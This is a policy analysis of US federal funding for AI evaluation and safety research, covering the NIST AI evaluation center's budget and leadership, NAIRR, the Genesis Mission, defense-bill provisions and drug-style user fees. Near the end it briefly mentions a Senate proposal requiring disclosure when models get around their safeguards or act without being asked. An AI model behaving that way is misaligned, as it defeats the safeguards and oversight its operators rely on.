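Official summaries can hide how much of the funding is earmarked. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary of the FY2026 bill described $1.25 billion as money "to spur research advances" in fields such as AI and quantum science, but about a third of it was earmarks.

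The final FY2026 total was higher than either the House subcommittee or the Senate committee had proposed, which is odd for a compromise. The most likely explanation is that negotiators combined the two chambers' lists of earmarked local projects, even though they cut the laboratories' funding.

Another $10 million would have doubled the center's funding, and it equals 1.5% of the money for NIST's earmarks. Congress might not have given the center that money even if it had dropped a few earmarks. The bill contained more than $1.7 billion in local projects across all its agencies, and the House passed the package that included it by 397 to 28. Some members might have been less willing to vote for it without a project at home, and the center's funding also depended on the bill passing. But given the size of the earmarks, it is hard to argue that Congress couldn't afford a larger center.

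Despite a smaller laboratory budget, NIST planned to spend $5 million more on all AI work in FY2026, a 10% increase. It planned much larger percentage increases for quantum research (45%) and biotechnology (40%). NIST funded these increases partly by cutting $57 million from its core measurement programs.

### What $10 million buys

NIST's request gives some idea of what an evaluation office would cost. The $16 million increase would create 34 positions, with salaries of up to $169,279 for senior technical staff. NIST assumed hiring would take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, or about $203,000 per person.

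At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 50 people if the center bought nothing else. But testing AI models also requires computing power and outside expertise. Less than a third of the requested increase is for pay and benefits, and much of the rest is for research contracts, other outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities.

The center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, so the requested $28 million would be about a third of the British figure.

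The British institute's budget might cover some research similar to the work on AI standards and measurement methods that NIST does outside the center. But even if all of NIST's $56 million for AI counted, the United States would be spending about 30% less than Britain, which has a much smaller AI industry. This comparison leaves out any testing by other agencies in either country.

Congress therefore can't explain the center's small budget by what such work normally costs. Britain's larger budget suggests that the $10 million reflects a political choice about the center's importance more than an estimate of what it needs. The larger budget doesn't prove that Britain's institute is better, since that would depend on what each institute finds and whether anyone acts on it.

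### Unspent money and the layoffs of 2025

In FY2025, NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI, or 75%, to salaries, contracts and other costs. It committed 97% of its money for quantum research and 98% of its money for biotechnology.

Delayed contracts or purchases are probably a better explanation than a staff shortage for why AI fell behind. NIST's AI programs had 81 positions in FY2025 and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff, a ratio of 83%. The ratio for the whole research account was also 83%.

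The unspent money remained available, and NIST planned to add $14.0 million of earlier funds to its $56.0 million for FY2026, bringing its AI spending for the year to $70.0 million. If NIST does so, the $73.0 million requested for FY2027 would increase actual AI spending by only 4%, although the appropriation would rise by 30%. NIST's tables do not show how much of the unspent money belonged to the center, so the center's own spending could change differently.

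The slow spending slightly weakens the case for a larger appropriation, and appropriators are likely to ask about it. But FY2025 brought federal layoffs and a change of mission for the center, so NIST may have had good reasons to put off new contracts. The center might still use a larger budget well in a calmer year.

The layoffs' effect on the center is harder to determine. NIST's research account fell from 2,675 positions in FY2025 to 2,450 in FY2026, a drop of 8%, while positions in AI rose from 81 to 93. The AI figures cover more than the center and don't give its headcount or the number of its employees who lost their jobs, so it could have lost staff while other teams gained them. Position counts also don't show whether newcomers replaced experienced staff.

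The FY2026 agreement requires agencies funded by the CJS bill to give 45 days' notice before layoffs. That would give appropriators some time to object but would not by itself protect anyone's job. Agencies also had to submit their spending plans within 45 days of the bill becoming law, which meant early March. In mid-June, NIST's plan was more than three months overdue.

### Two directors and no reports

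The center's leadership was unstable throughout 2026. ABC News reported that a new director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the acting director has been Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed in May to lead NIST. He therefore runs the whole agency as well as an office that is trying to keep up with the largest AI companies.

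The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. By August, Congress had begun to ask why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and the AP's report gives no official reason for the halt.

Several explanations are plausible, and all could be true at once. The center may have lacked a director willing to approve reports. It also has a role in the administration's pre-release testing of models, and companies may have insisted on secrecy for unreleased models. Or officials may not have wanted to publish results that would embarrass an American company or the government. If the center resumed publishing under a permanent director but left out unreleased models, that would be evidence for the first two explanations.

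The halt conflicts with NIST's budget request, which set a target of eight published reports on frontier models in FY2027 if Congress approved the increase and four if it didn't. By FY2029, the targets would rise to twelve with the increase and five without it. Of the $16 million increase, $5 million was for researching and publishing evaluations. FY2027 is already under way, so the center will need to start publishing again soon to meet even the lower target.

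Congress has no firm way to make it do so, because the targets are NIST's own and no law requires the center to publish anything. The Associated Press report contrasts the center's work with federal car safety testing. The government crashes cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet, while the AI center tests models that companies choose to submit. Now that publication has stopped, outsiders can't easily judge how hard those tests are or whether a company changed anything because of them.

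### Reporting to the White House

Control of the center seems to have begun shifting before the dispute over its reports became public. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the center. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center's director started and left within days around the same time, but neither news report connects the two events.

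Three of the center's senior officials would now report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe the center's officials reporting to the White House, but they differ on how formal the arrangement is.

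Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do the work. Even if no official orders a change, evaluators who know that their supervisors want American AI companies to succeed may avoid testing for certain dangers or describe a bad result cautiously.

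No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding, but the halt in publication would make such a change hard to detect, because outsiders have no new reports to compare with what the center's staff found. There would be less reason to worry if the center published an evaluation damaging to a major American developer and the White House did not interfere.

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. More attention is plausible, because if the center's staff worked with the White House every day, a warning before a major release might reach a decision-maker in hours, while a report that had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department could take much longer.

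The case for more money is weaker. Kratsios's office had a budget of about $8 million in FY2026, less than the center's, and the president requested the same amount for FY2027, so the office has little to share. The administration had already requested the center's large increase in April, before the reported move in October, and Congress will now decide. The White House could ask for more in its FY2028 budget, but in recent years Congress has given little weight to the president's requests for science agencies.

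The White House could help release money that Congress has already provided. Someone close to the president might have been able to speed up the review of NIST's spending plan. The same influence could delay money for an office whose findings the president disliked. I think the critics have the better argument, because the likely financial benefit is small and the center already had few protections for its independence.

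OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may want a competent government tester, or it may prefer one federal office to many state regulators. Either way, the center would be in a stronger position to accept help from companies it tests if it published its results.

### The center on the five tests

The first column of terms below uses the FY2027 request for money and the center's original arrangements for everything else.

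| Test | As proposed | Early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $27–28 million for FY2027 | FY2026 rate, $10–11 million a year | About 36–41%, provisionally |
| Mission | Advance the science of AI safety | Test models and promote American AI | Diluted |
| Home agency | NIST | NIST, with senior staff answering to the White House | Pass on paper |
| Powers and independence | Voluntary testing, with published results | Voluntary testing, without published results | Fail |
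| Duration | No end date | Open after three years | Pass so far |

Funding could increase when Congress settles the FY2027 appropriations bill, but an authorization alone would not increase it, whether for $20 million or $100 million a year.

The language describing the center's mission has changed more than its planned work, although no one can be sure until the center hires the staff NIST has requested. NIST's request begins with American "marketplace dominance" and promises to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". But $11 million of the $16 million increase would pay for rapid testing of what models can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The new positions include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, who would be of little use to a center focused only on promoting American companies.

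The center has lost its public voice, and perhaps its distance from the officials who set AI policy, though Congress did not vote for either change. It never had the power to demand a model or block its release.

The center has outlasted the administration that created it, unlike many offices founded by executive decision. The FY2026 agreement gives it a little protection by naming it, because programs that Congress names in its report "shall not be subject to reductions or reprogramming without prior approval" from the appropriations committees. But this protection means little when the center's funding is set only as a maximum.

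## What became of the larger proposals for public AI research?

Congress has never appropriated close to the $32 billion a year that a federal commission and a group of senators recommended for civilian AI work. A shared computing resource for researchers, priced at $2.6 billion over six years, received $30 million in FY2026. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, but Congress had appropriated only about $300 million for it. Safety research probably received a very small share of federal AI spending, though it isn't listed separately in the budgets.

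### The $32 billion goal

The National Security Commission on AI wanted spending to double every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026, which implies $2 billion in FY2022 and $8 billion in FY2024. In May 2024 a Senate working group revived the $32 billion figure in a policy roadmap. Two of the group's four members were Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, the sponsors of the Endless Frontier Act. The others were Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat.

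The roadmap proposed at least $32 billion a year in nondefense spending, which would cover more than research. Its list included CHIPS and Science Act programs that Congress had authorized but not funded, prize competitions, the computing resource and the AI Safety Institute, but the senators did not say how much each should get. They suggested using emergency appropriations to reach that level, which would have kept the added money outside the spending caps then in force.

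Congress passed no such bill, and its regular appropriations stayed far below the goal. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which runs ten of the national laboratories, received $8.25 billion in FY2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Together with the entire budgets of NSF and NIST, the total was $18.8 billion. Even if all of that money had gone to AI research, it would have met only 59% of the goal. By federal agencies' own counts, civilian AI research came to roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, depending on how they treated projects that only use AI as a tool.

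The $32 billion goal never became a bill, so nobody in Congress had to vote on it. Schumer also lost his position as majority leader after the 2024 election. Heinrich sat on the Appropriations Committee and Rounds sits on it now, but neither ran the subcommittee that funds NSF and NIST. Berry and Fowler's research suggests that an ordinary seat on the committee brings little extra money.

### What the 2020 law authorized

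Congress had already authorized AI research on a much smaller scale in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

| Agency | FY2021 | FY2025 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $868m | $1,055m | $4.8bn |
| Energy Department | $200m | $262m | $1.2bn |
| NIST | $64m | $94m | $0.4bn |
| Total | $1,132m | $1,411m | $6.3bn |

The table leaves out $10 million for an AI center at the federal weather and ocean agency. The act's largest annual authorization, in its final year, was only about 4% of the $32 billion.

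Congress mostly appropriates research money without dividing it by subject, so the amounts the agencies received for AI are hard to determine exactly. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025, or 54% of its authorization. NSF said it spent more than $700 million a year on AI in those years, roughly 70% of the $1.0 billion authorized for FY2024. The Energy Department's AI work is spread across its science programs, so the department has no comparable figure.

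These shares are higher than the 25% of its authorization that NSF's technology directorate received, partly because the 2020 act's targets were easier to meet. NSF was already spending heavily on AI when Congress passed the act, and the amount authorized for NSF rose by only about 5% a year. The shares don't show that the act caused the spending, because NSF decides how much of its research account goes to AI. The authorizations ended with FY2025.

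### The National AI Research Resource

The 2020 act also set up a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The resource would give university researchers and students the computing power, data and software that large companies have and most universities can't afford. The task force started work in June 2021 and held 11 public meetings, according to NSF. It published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

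Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) puts the request at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that was for computers and the organizations that would run them. According to the reasoning quoted in HPCwire, each system would last about six years, so the government should invest $750 million in new ones every two years to keep up with the technology. Three rounds would cost $2.25 billion, leaving about $350 million for everything else, including the organization in charge of the resource.

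NSF began a pilot of the resource in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, and Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years. AIP reported that science groups were still describing the resource to appropriators as "in a small pilot phase" in May 2026.

For FY2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the final agreement used the Senate's figure. That was 7% of the task force's plan, which averaged $433 million a year. The task force had estimated that advanced computing cost about $53 million per 1,000 users. By that rough measure, $30 million would serve fewer than 600 people, although companies and other agencies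 also contribute resources.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the money, welcomed it as an investment that "plants a seed that will grow a forest" (MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*). The funding may grow, but at $30 million a year the pilot would need 25 years of appropriations to buy one set of machines, and the task force's estimate assumed a new set every two years.

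### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act would have made the research resource permanent. Members of both chambers introduced it in July 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, according to GovInfo, and the House Science Committee did so on 11 September. The bill then expired, along with the AI Safety Institute bills that the committees had approved on the same days.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. According to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025), the main change was to invite the private sector to share the cost, which the sponsors said would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". The bill authorized no specific sum. The Computing Research Association attributed both choices to the budget climate (CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*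 (2025)). It worried that if Congress created the resource without funding it, NSF would have to run it with money from other programs, and donations would be unlikely to make up the difference.

The House Science Committee approved a new version of H.R. 2385 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the same day it approved H.R. 9363, the bill on the federal AI evaluation center. Roll Call reported Obernolte's argument that without such a resource, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists no action after the committee vote.

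The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), still authorizes no sum. It creates the resource only if NSF's director decides that the pilot "is successful", and it sets no criteria or deadline for that decision. A director who didn't want the resource could therefore probably leave it as a pilot without breaking the law. President Trump has revoked the executive order that the text cites as the pilot's origin.

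The text lets NSF charge users for access. It requires a free tier, but its size would depend on how much Congress appropriated and how much demand NSF expected. Low funding would therefore most hurt researchers without other grants, whom the task force most wanted to help.

That day the committee also voted 33 to 0 for the NSF AI Education Act, which would authorize $1.1 billion a year from 2027 to 2031 for scholarships, teacher training and related work, according to the Congressional Budget Office. That is more than 50 times the yearly amount in H.R. 9363. Education money can reach schools and colleges in every district, which may explain some of the difference. But appropriators have not agreed to fund the bill. Both bills received unanimous votes, though one authorizes $5.3 billion over five years and the other authorizes nothing, so a unanimous vote says little about how much money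 a bill authorizes.

### How much went to safety?

NSF's main grant program for AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in 2023 with about $20 million for two years. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, and the related foundation Good Ventures. The first round of grants, made that year, totaled $10.9 million.

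The program funded research on how to show, with evidence, that a machine-learning system will stay within stated safety limits, including in situations its designers did not foresee. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it better at its ordinary task. That rule guarded against the kind of relabeling the National Academies had found in nanotechnology.

The program's budget of about $10 million a year equaled roughly 1.4% of NSF's AI spending, and the federal share was smaller because private money covered part of the budget. If NSF had followed the genome institute's 5% rule, it would have spent at least $35 million a year.

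The 1.4% leaves out other NSF spending that could count as safety research, depending on the definition. NSF and NIST put $20 million into an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, and NSF gave $9 million to a project that lets researchers study the inner workings of large language models. Such interpretability research can help find dangerous behavior, but it can also help developers build more capable models.

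Federal budgets don't show whether safety's share of AI research funding has risen since 2020. Agencies report their AI research spending to a White House program that coordinates computing research, and the program publishes totals by agency but no separate figure for safety. The nanotechnology budget, by contrast, has a "responsible development" category. NIST's budget request comes closest to a safety figure, because it shows planned spending on the evaluation center. A member of Congress who wanted to know safety's share would have to ask each agency to go through its grants.

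Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has no obvious successor. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from NSF and the center. The recommendation does not itself provide any money. The House committee report for FY2026 encouraged NSF to "support research on AI's implications on society", and the FY2027 report has the same sentence, according to COSSA. It names no amount, so NSF could satisfy it with a single grant, and AI's effects on society include many subjects other than safety.

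Some of the other bills from the June markup come closer. The Workforce for AI Trust Act would have NSF pay for fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI systems. According to the House Science Committee, members added support for independent testing and approved the bill 35 to 0. Another bill would have NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting AI failures and a national database of them. These bills would mostly train people and collect information, and none would restore a dedicated fund for university research on making AI systems safe.

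### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers access to AI tools, data and the Energy Department's supercomputers. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 scientific challenges, from childhood cancer to nuclear forensics. None is about the safety of AI itself, and the closest is a plan to use AI to detect biological threats. Some of the research projects may still test how reliable AI tools are, since scientists need to trust the results.

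The statement doesn't break down the $5 billion, and it describes some non-cash contributions, such as datasets and access to laboratories. The best public accounting is UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), which a lobbyist wrote for a group of universities and companies that do research together. Most of the table comes from that account, and NASA's figure comes from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

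| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | About $300m | Appropriated for the mission |
| NIH | Over $1.2bn | FY2026 awards and planned FY2027 spending |
| Defense Department, FY2026 | Over $200m | From its existing budget |
| Defense Department, FY2027 | Over $1.3bn | Not yet appropriated |
| NSF | Up to $583m | Awards and a possible new program |
| NASA | Over $100m | Estimate for the next few years |
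| Companies | $2.4bn | AI tools and computing credits, not federal money |

The federal rows add up to about $3.7 billion. Congress had provided only the $300 million, or 6% of the announced total, for the mission.

Much of the rest comes from budgets that Congress approved for broader purposes. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NIH described its $1.2 billion as "aligned" with the mission's goals, so some of it may pay for research that NIH would have funded anyway.

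Committee members asked whether the White House was moving about $1.5 billion at NSF to its own initiatives. Kratsios replied that the White House doesn't choose individual NSF grants and referred questions about the allocation to NSF. According to UIDP, congressional staff also worried that the mission would take money from programs Congress had already funded.

The Genesis Mission may already be absorbing NAIRR, one of the larger proposals. NSF told researchers that projects aligned with Genesis could apply for NAIRR's computing resources, and UIDP thought NAIRR was starting to look like an exclusive support service for the mission. If so, researchers in AI safety or any other field would have trouble getting computing time if their work did not fit one of the mission's challenges, even though nobody had cut NAIRR's $30 million. The CREATE AI Act might not prevent this, because it leaves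 most decisions about access to NSF.

Separately, the Energy Department announced in July more than $800 million in support from outside partners, mostly computing credits, access to models and expertise, with some direct funding (Department of Energy (2026)). *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* reported that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google (Edwards (2026)). The two totals may overlap.

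Credits are useful to researchers who would otherwise have to buy computing time. But the companies set the credits' stated value, and a credit for an idle machine costs its owner much less than that. Researchers can't use most credits to pay salaries, and a company can decline to renew them. A group that depended on a developer's credits to study that developer's models would also have a conflict of interest.

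### Does Congress prefer Genesis to safety?

The $5 billion is mainly evidence of the administration's priorities, because the executive branch used its freedom over large research accounts to direct that much toward AI for science. It could have used the same freedom to fund safety. NSF could fund a program the size of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems each year with less than 0.2% of its $7.2 billion research account, without any new law.

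Congress itself provided about $300 million for Genesis, $30 million for NAIRR and at most $10 million for the center, which is a narrower gap but still a large one. These ratios do not show how Congress ranks the three programs, because supercomputers and laboratory equipment cost far more than a staff of evaluators. The sums also come from different bills with separate spending ceilings, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have their own supporters in Congress.

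The House's response to the FY2027 request suggests that its appropriators support AI for science but won't sacrifice other research to pay for it. The president asked for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. Nearly all of it would have come from the Office of Science, whose biological and environmental research would have fallen by 54%. The House bill gave the new office no money, raised the Office of Science's funding to $8.5 billion, and restored most of the money for biological and environmental research. The House Appropriations Committee said the bill would also increase support for AI, including Genesis.

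The final FY2027 bills will be better evidence. The president has requested about $1 billion for Genesis next year, according to UIDP, and $27–28 million for the center. If Congress funded most of the Genesis request but held the center at $10 million, it would be harder to attribute the difference to the administration alone.

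## Which ways of funding AI evaluation are most likely to last?

Compulsory fees on companies and money that Congress provides for several years at once are the hardest funding for later appropriators to take away. Neither makes an evaluation office independent, and fees may make it less so. A law that sets out the office's duties protects its independence better but provides no money for staff.

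### Are science bills a fair comparison?

Most of the evidence on how Congress treats technology proposals comes from bills worth tens of billions of dollars. The federal AI evaluation center had a ceiling of $10 million in FY2026, about 0.01% of the bill that funds it. Appropriators could double its budget without making noticeable cuts elsewhere. NSF's technology directorate, by contrast, would have needed billions in new money every year.

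The center also gives members less to fight over. Senators could argue about whether $17 billion should go to universities or to national laboratories in their own states, but an office with a few dozen evaluators has little money to distribute. Part of its work concerns national security, which helps explain why members of both parties voted for H.R. 9363 in committee.

Support for testing can also grow quickly after something goes wrong. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. AI may be following a similar path on a smaller scale, since interest in federal testing revived in April 2026 after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks.

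The record of small programs is less encouraging. Congress closed OTA even though doing so saved very little, and the House has since refused twice to give the office even $2.5 million. Congress can easily drop a small budget line because few people lose anything. The center is also easier to cut because it has no money to spread among the states, and so has few people outside Washington to defend it.

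The center also depends on many of the same institutions as NSF. The House Science Committee writes authorizing bills for both, and the same subcommittees fund them under the same spending ceiling. Officials and members of Congress have been at least as willing to rename the center as NSF's directorate.

Incidents often bring agencies new duties sooner than new budgets. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) major powers in 1938 and again in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. By the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers and often took about two years to approve a new drug, so Congress began charging drug companies fees.

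NSF's history is therefore a poor guide to how much money the center will get, and OTA's is a better one. The science bills are more useful for predicting what happens to a proposal's terms, because in both cases committees added tasks without adding money. The FY2027 spending bill will be a good test of whether the center's small size and security work help it win funding. They probably helped if Congress grants the $27–28 million request, and probably didn't help much if it keeps the center at about $10 million after a year of growing concern about AI.

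### A $100 million request

Suppose the president asked for $100 million a year for AI evaluation, the amount in the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan. The table shows what would remain if Congress treated that request as it treated earlier proposals.

| Earlier case | Share retained | Result for a $100m request |
|---|---|---|
| OTA revival, 2019 | 0% | $0 |
| NSF technology directorate, against the 2020 bill | About 4% | $4m |
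| National AI Research Resource, FY2026 | 7% | $7m |
| ARPA-H, first year | 15% | $15m |
| The center, if it gets $10–11m of the $27–28m requested for FY2027 | 36–41% | $36–41m |
| Semiconductor programs, 2021–22 | About 100% | $100m |

The results run from nothing to the full amount, so these cases don't rule out any outcome. Even without OTA, the highest result is 25 times the lowest. At NIST's estimate of about $203,000 per employee, $4 million would pay for about 20 people and leave nothing for computing power. With $100 million, the center would have a larger budget than its British counterpart.

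These figures are not a forecast. The starting amounts came from different kinds of sources, including a House spending bill, a task force's plan and a president's request. Sponsors who expect to keep a tenth of what they request can also ask for ten times as much, which lowers the share they keep without changing the amount they get. The table doesn't show how likely each outcome is, so an average of the rows would mean nothing.

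This year's budget is a better starting point for estimating next year's than the president's request is, as it has been for NSF. On that basis, the center would get about $10 million even if the president requested $100 million.

### Authorizations and report language

A stand-alone authorization such as H.R. 9363 would stop a commerce secretary from closing the center or entirely changing its job by announcement. But it wouldn't guarantee any money. OTA's founding act is still in force, three decades after Congress stopped funding the office.

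H.R. 8516, another House bill, states this limit openly. Its text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, would have NIST create the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress provided nothing, NIST would have no duty to open it. (The bill does list safety among the qualities the center would evaluate, a word that H.R. 9363 leaves out.)

Report language, by contrast, can direct money to an office that no law has established. Appropriators can add a sentence during their ordinary negotiations, which is how the center got its $10 million ceiling, but they can also leave it out the next year.

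The easiest improvement for the center's supporters to win may be changing the wording of its funding from "up to" to "no less than", but only a minimum written into statute, like the genome ethics program's, would bind NIST.

### The defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so sponsors of other bills often try to attach theirs to it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law this way on 1 January 2021. But Congress left the AI Safety Institute out of the defense act passed in 2024. The next year's bill was more than 3,000 pages long, but negotiators dropped a plan, supported by President Trump, to override state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that they also left out a renewal of the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies replace old computer systems.

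The FY2026 act created bodies in the Pentagon to assess AI. One team must write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and apply it to major systems by January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that this closely follows the administration's AI Action Plan, which gave NIST and the center a part in improving the Pentagon's AI standards.

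The required assessments will have a large gap because they cover only "major" systems. The definition includes systems with at least 500 users in the department each year and excludes those used only for research or testing (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A powerful model that a small team used for sensitive work could therefore be exempt.

The same act created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including how the Pentagon should evaluate it. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and will close at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it as of the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

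The act also provided for a National Security and Defense AI Institute. During work on the FY2027 bill, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed asking the Pentagon for its plan to establish one, according to a House Armed Services Committee list of amendments. In these cases the defense act gave officials new tasks and deadlines, but like an NSF authorization, a defense authorization doesn't provide money.

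The FY2027 versions continue in the same direction. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report and fix failures and security flaws in the Pentagon's AI. It would also require new rules on testing and human involvement for autonomous weapons, and a framework for deploying new models faster.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has more than a dozen sections on AI. They cover topics such as security standards for AI agents, biosecurity requirements for models the Pentagon buys, and human oversight of the use of force. None of the section headings mentions the Commerce Department's center.

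Before passing its bill, the House adopted an amendment that would end any pilot program in the act within two years, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments. A sponsor who started AI testing as a pilot would have little time to make it permanent. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, won amendments on moving military cargo by road and rail and on pyrotechnic devices for jet engines, but neither concerned the center.

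The bill also faces an unusually difficult year. On 14 July the Senate failed to begin debate on its version, and on 22 July the House passed its own by only 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still had only a Senate committee text to compare with the House bill. The final negotiations are probably the best chance for H.R. 9363 to become law before it expires on 3 January.

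Congress could also use the Pentagon's buying power. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report the theft of a model or similar incidents within 72 hours, and would also have to disclose cases where a model got around its safeguards or acted without being asked. Section 1634 of the Senate defense bill has nearly the same title as the proposal, so it may already include parts of it.

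This would be a cheap way to get information, because the companies would do most of the work. However, the Pentagon wants to use these models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon has also been in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and left Anthropic out of its new AI agreements in May. A testing office that worked for the Pentagon would have a customer with strong views on how cautious AI suppliers should be.

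The defense budget is still an attractive source of money for AI evaluation. For FY2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1.07 trillion for the Defense Department, about 13 times the size of the FY2026 Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill. A testing office funded there would not have to compete with the FBI or NASA.

### Money provided in advance

Congress can put several years of money into the law that creates a program, as it did for semiconductors in 2022. H.R. 9363 would authorize $120 million for the center over six years, which is about a quarter of 1% of the money Congress put into the Commerce Department's chip fund.

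Sponsors would still need a bill to put the money in. One possibility is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defense through reconciliation in FY2027. But both chambers have to agree, and Democrats take control of the House in January, so Republicans could no longer pass such a bill alone.

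A lump sum also runs out. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that military programs need "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" instead of occasional large payments. Skilled evaluators have other job offers, and some would leave as the last year of funding approached.

Money provided in advance protects a program from later appropriators much better than it does from the executive branch, which took back up to $7.4 billion from the semiconductor nonprofit Natcast.

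### Fees on AI companies

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is the best-known American example of companies paying for their own review. A drug company pays a fee when it applies for approval and yearly fees for drugs on the market. The application fee has recently been more than $4 million when clinical data is included. In return, the FDA aims to review most applications by agreed deadlines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and the typical time to approve a standard new drug roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. Fees now fund about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

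Drug companies want quick decisions from the FDA, so they have a reason to lobby for the fees they pay it. Congress has renewed the fees every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027. The FDA may collect them only if its ordinary appropriations stay above a minimum that rises with inflation, which discourages Congress from replacing appropriations with fees.

But the FDA still needs a yearly appropriations act to collect and spend drug fees, and during a shutdown it can't accept new applications that require a fee. The June draft would have let the AI center spend its fees without that yearly permission.

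Critics argue that the fees led the FDA to treat drug companies as customers. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over its goals for the next five years. For the first decade, it also couldn't use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market. The money therefore sped up the approval of new drugs but did little to catch problems afterward.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even if the finding was correct, the deadlines, rather than the fees, may have caused the harm. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency, or charge fees without setting deadlines.

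Under current rules, fees would be harder to apply to AI evaluation than to drug review. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, so it has to pay. The center in H.R. 9363 would test only the models that companies chose to submit, and a charge for each test would give them a reason to submit fewer. For fees to work, Congress would have to make testing compulsory, as the MONITOR Act would, or charge every large developer whether or not it submitted a model.

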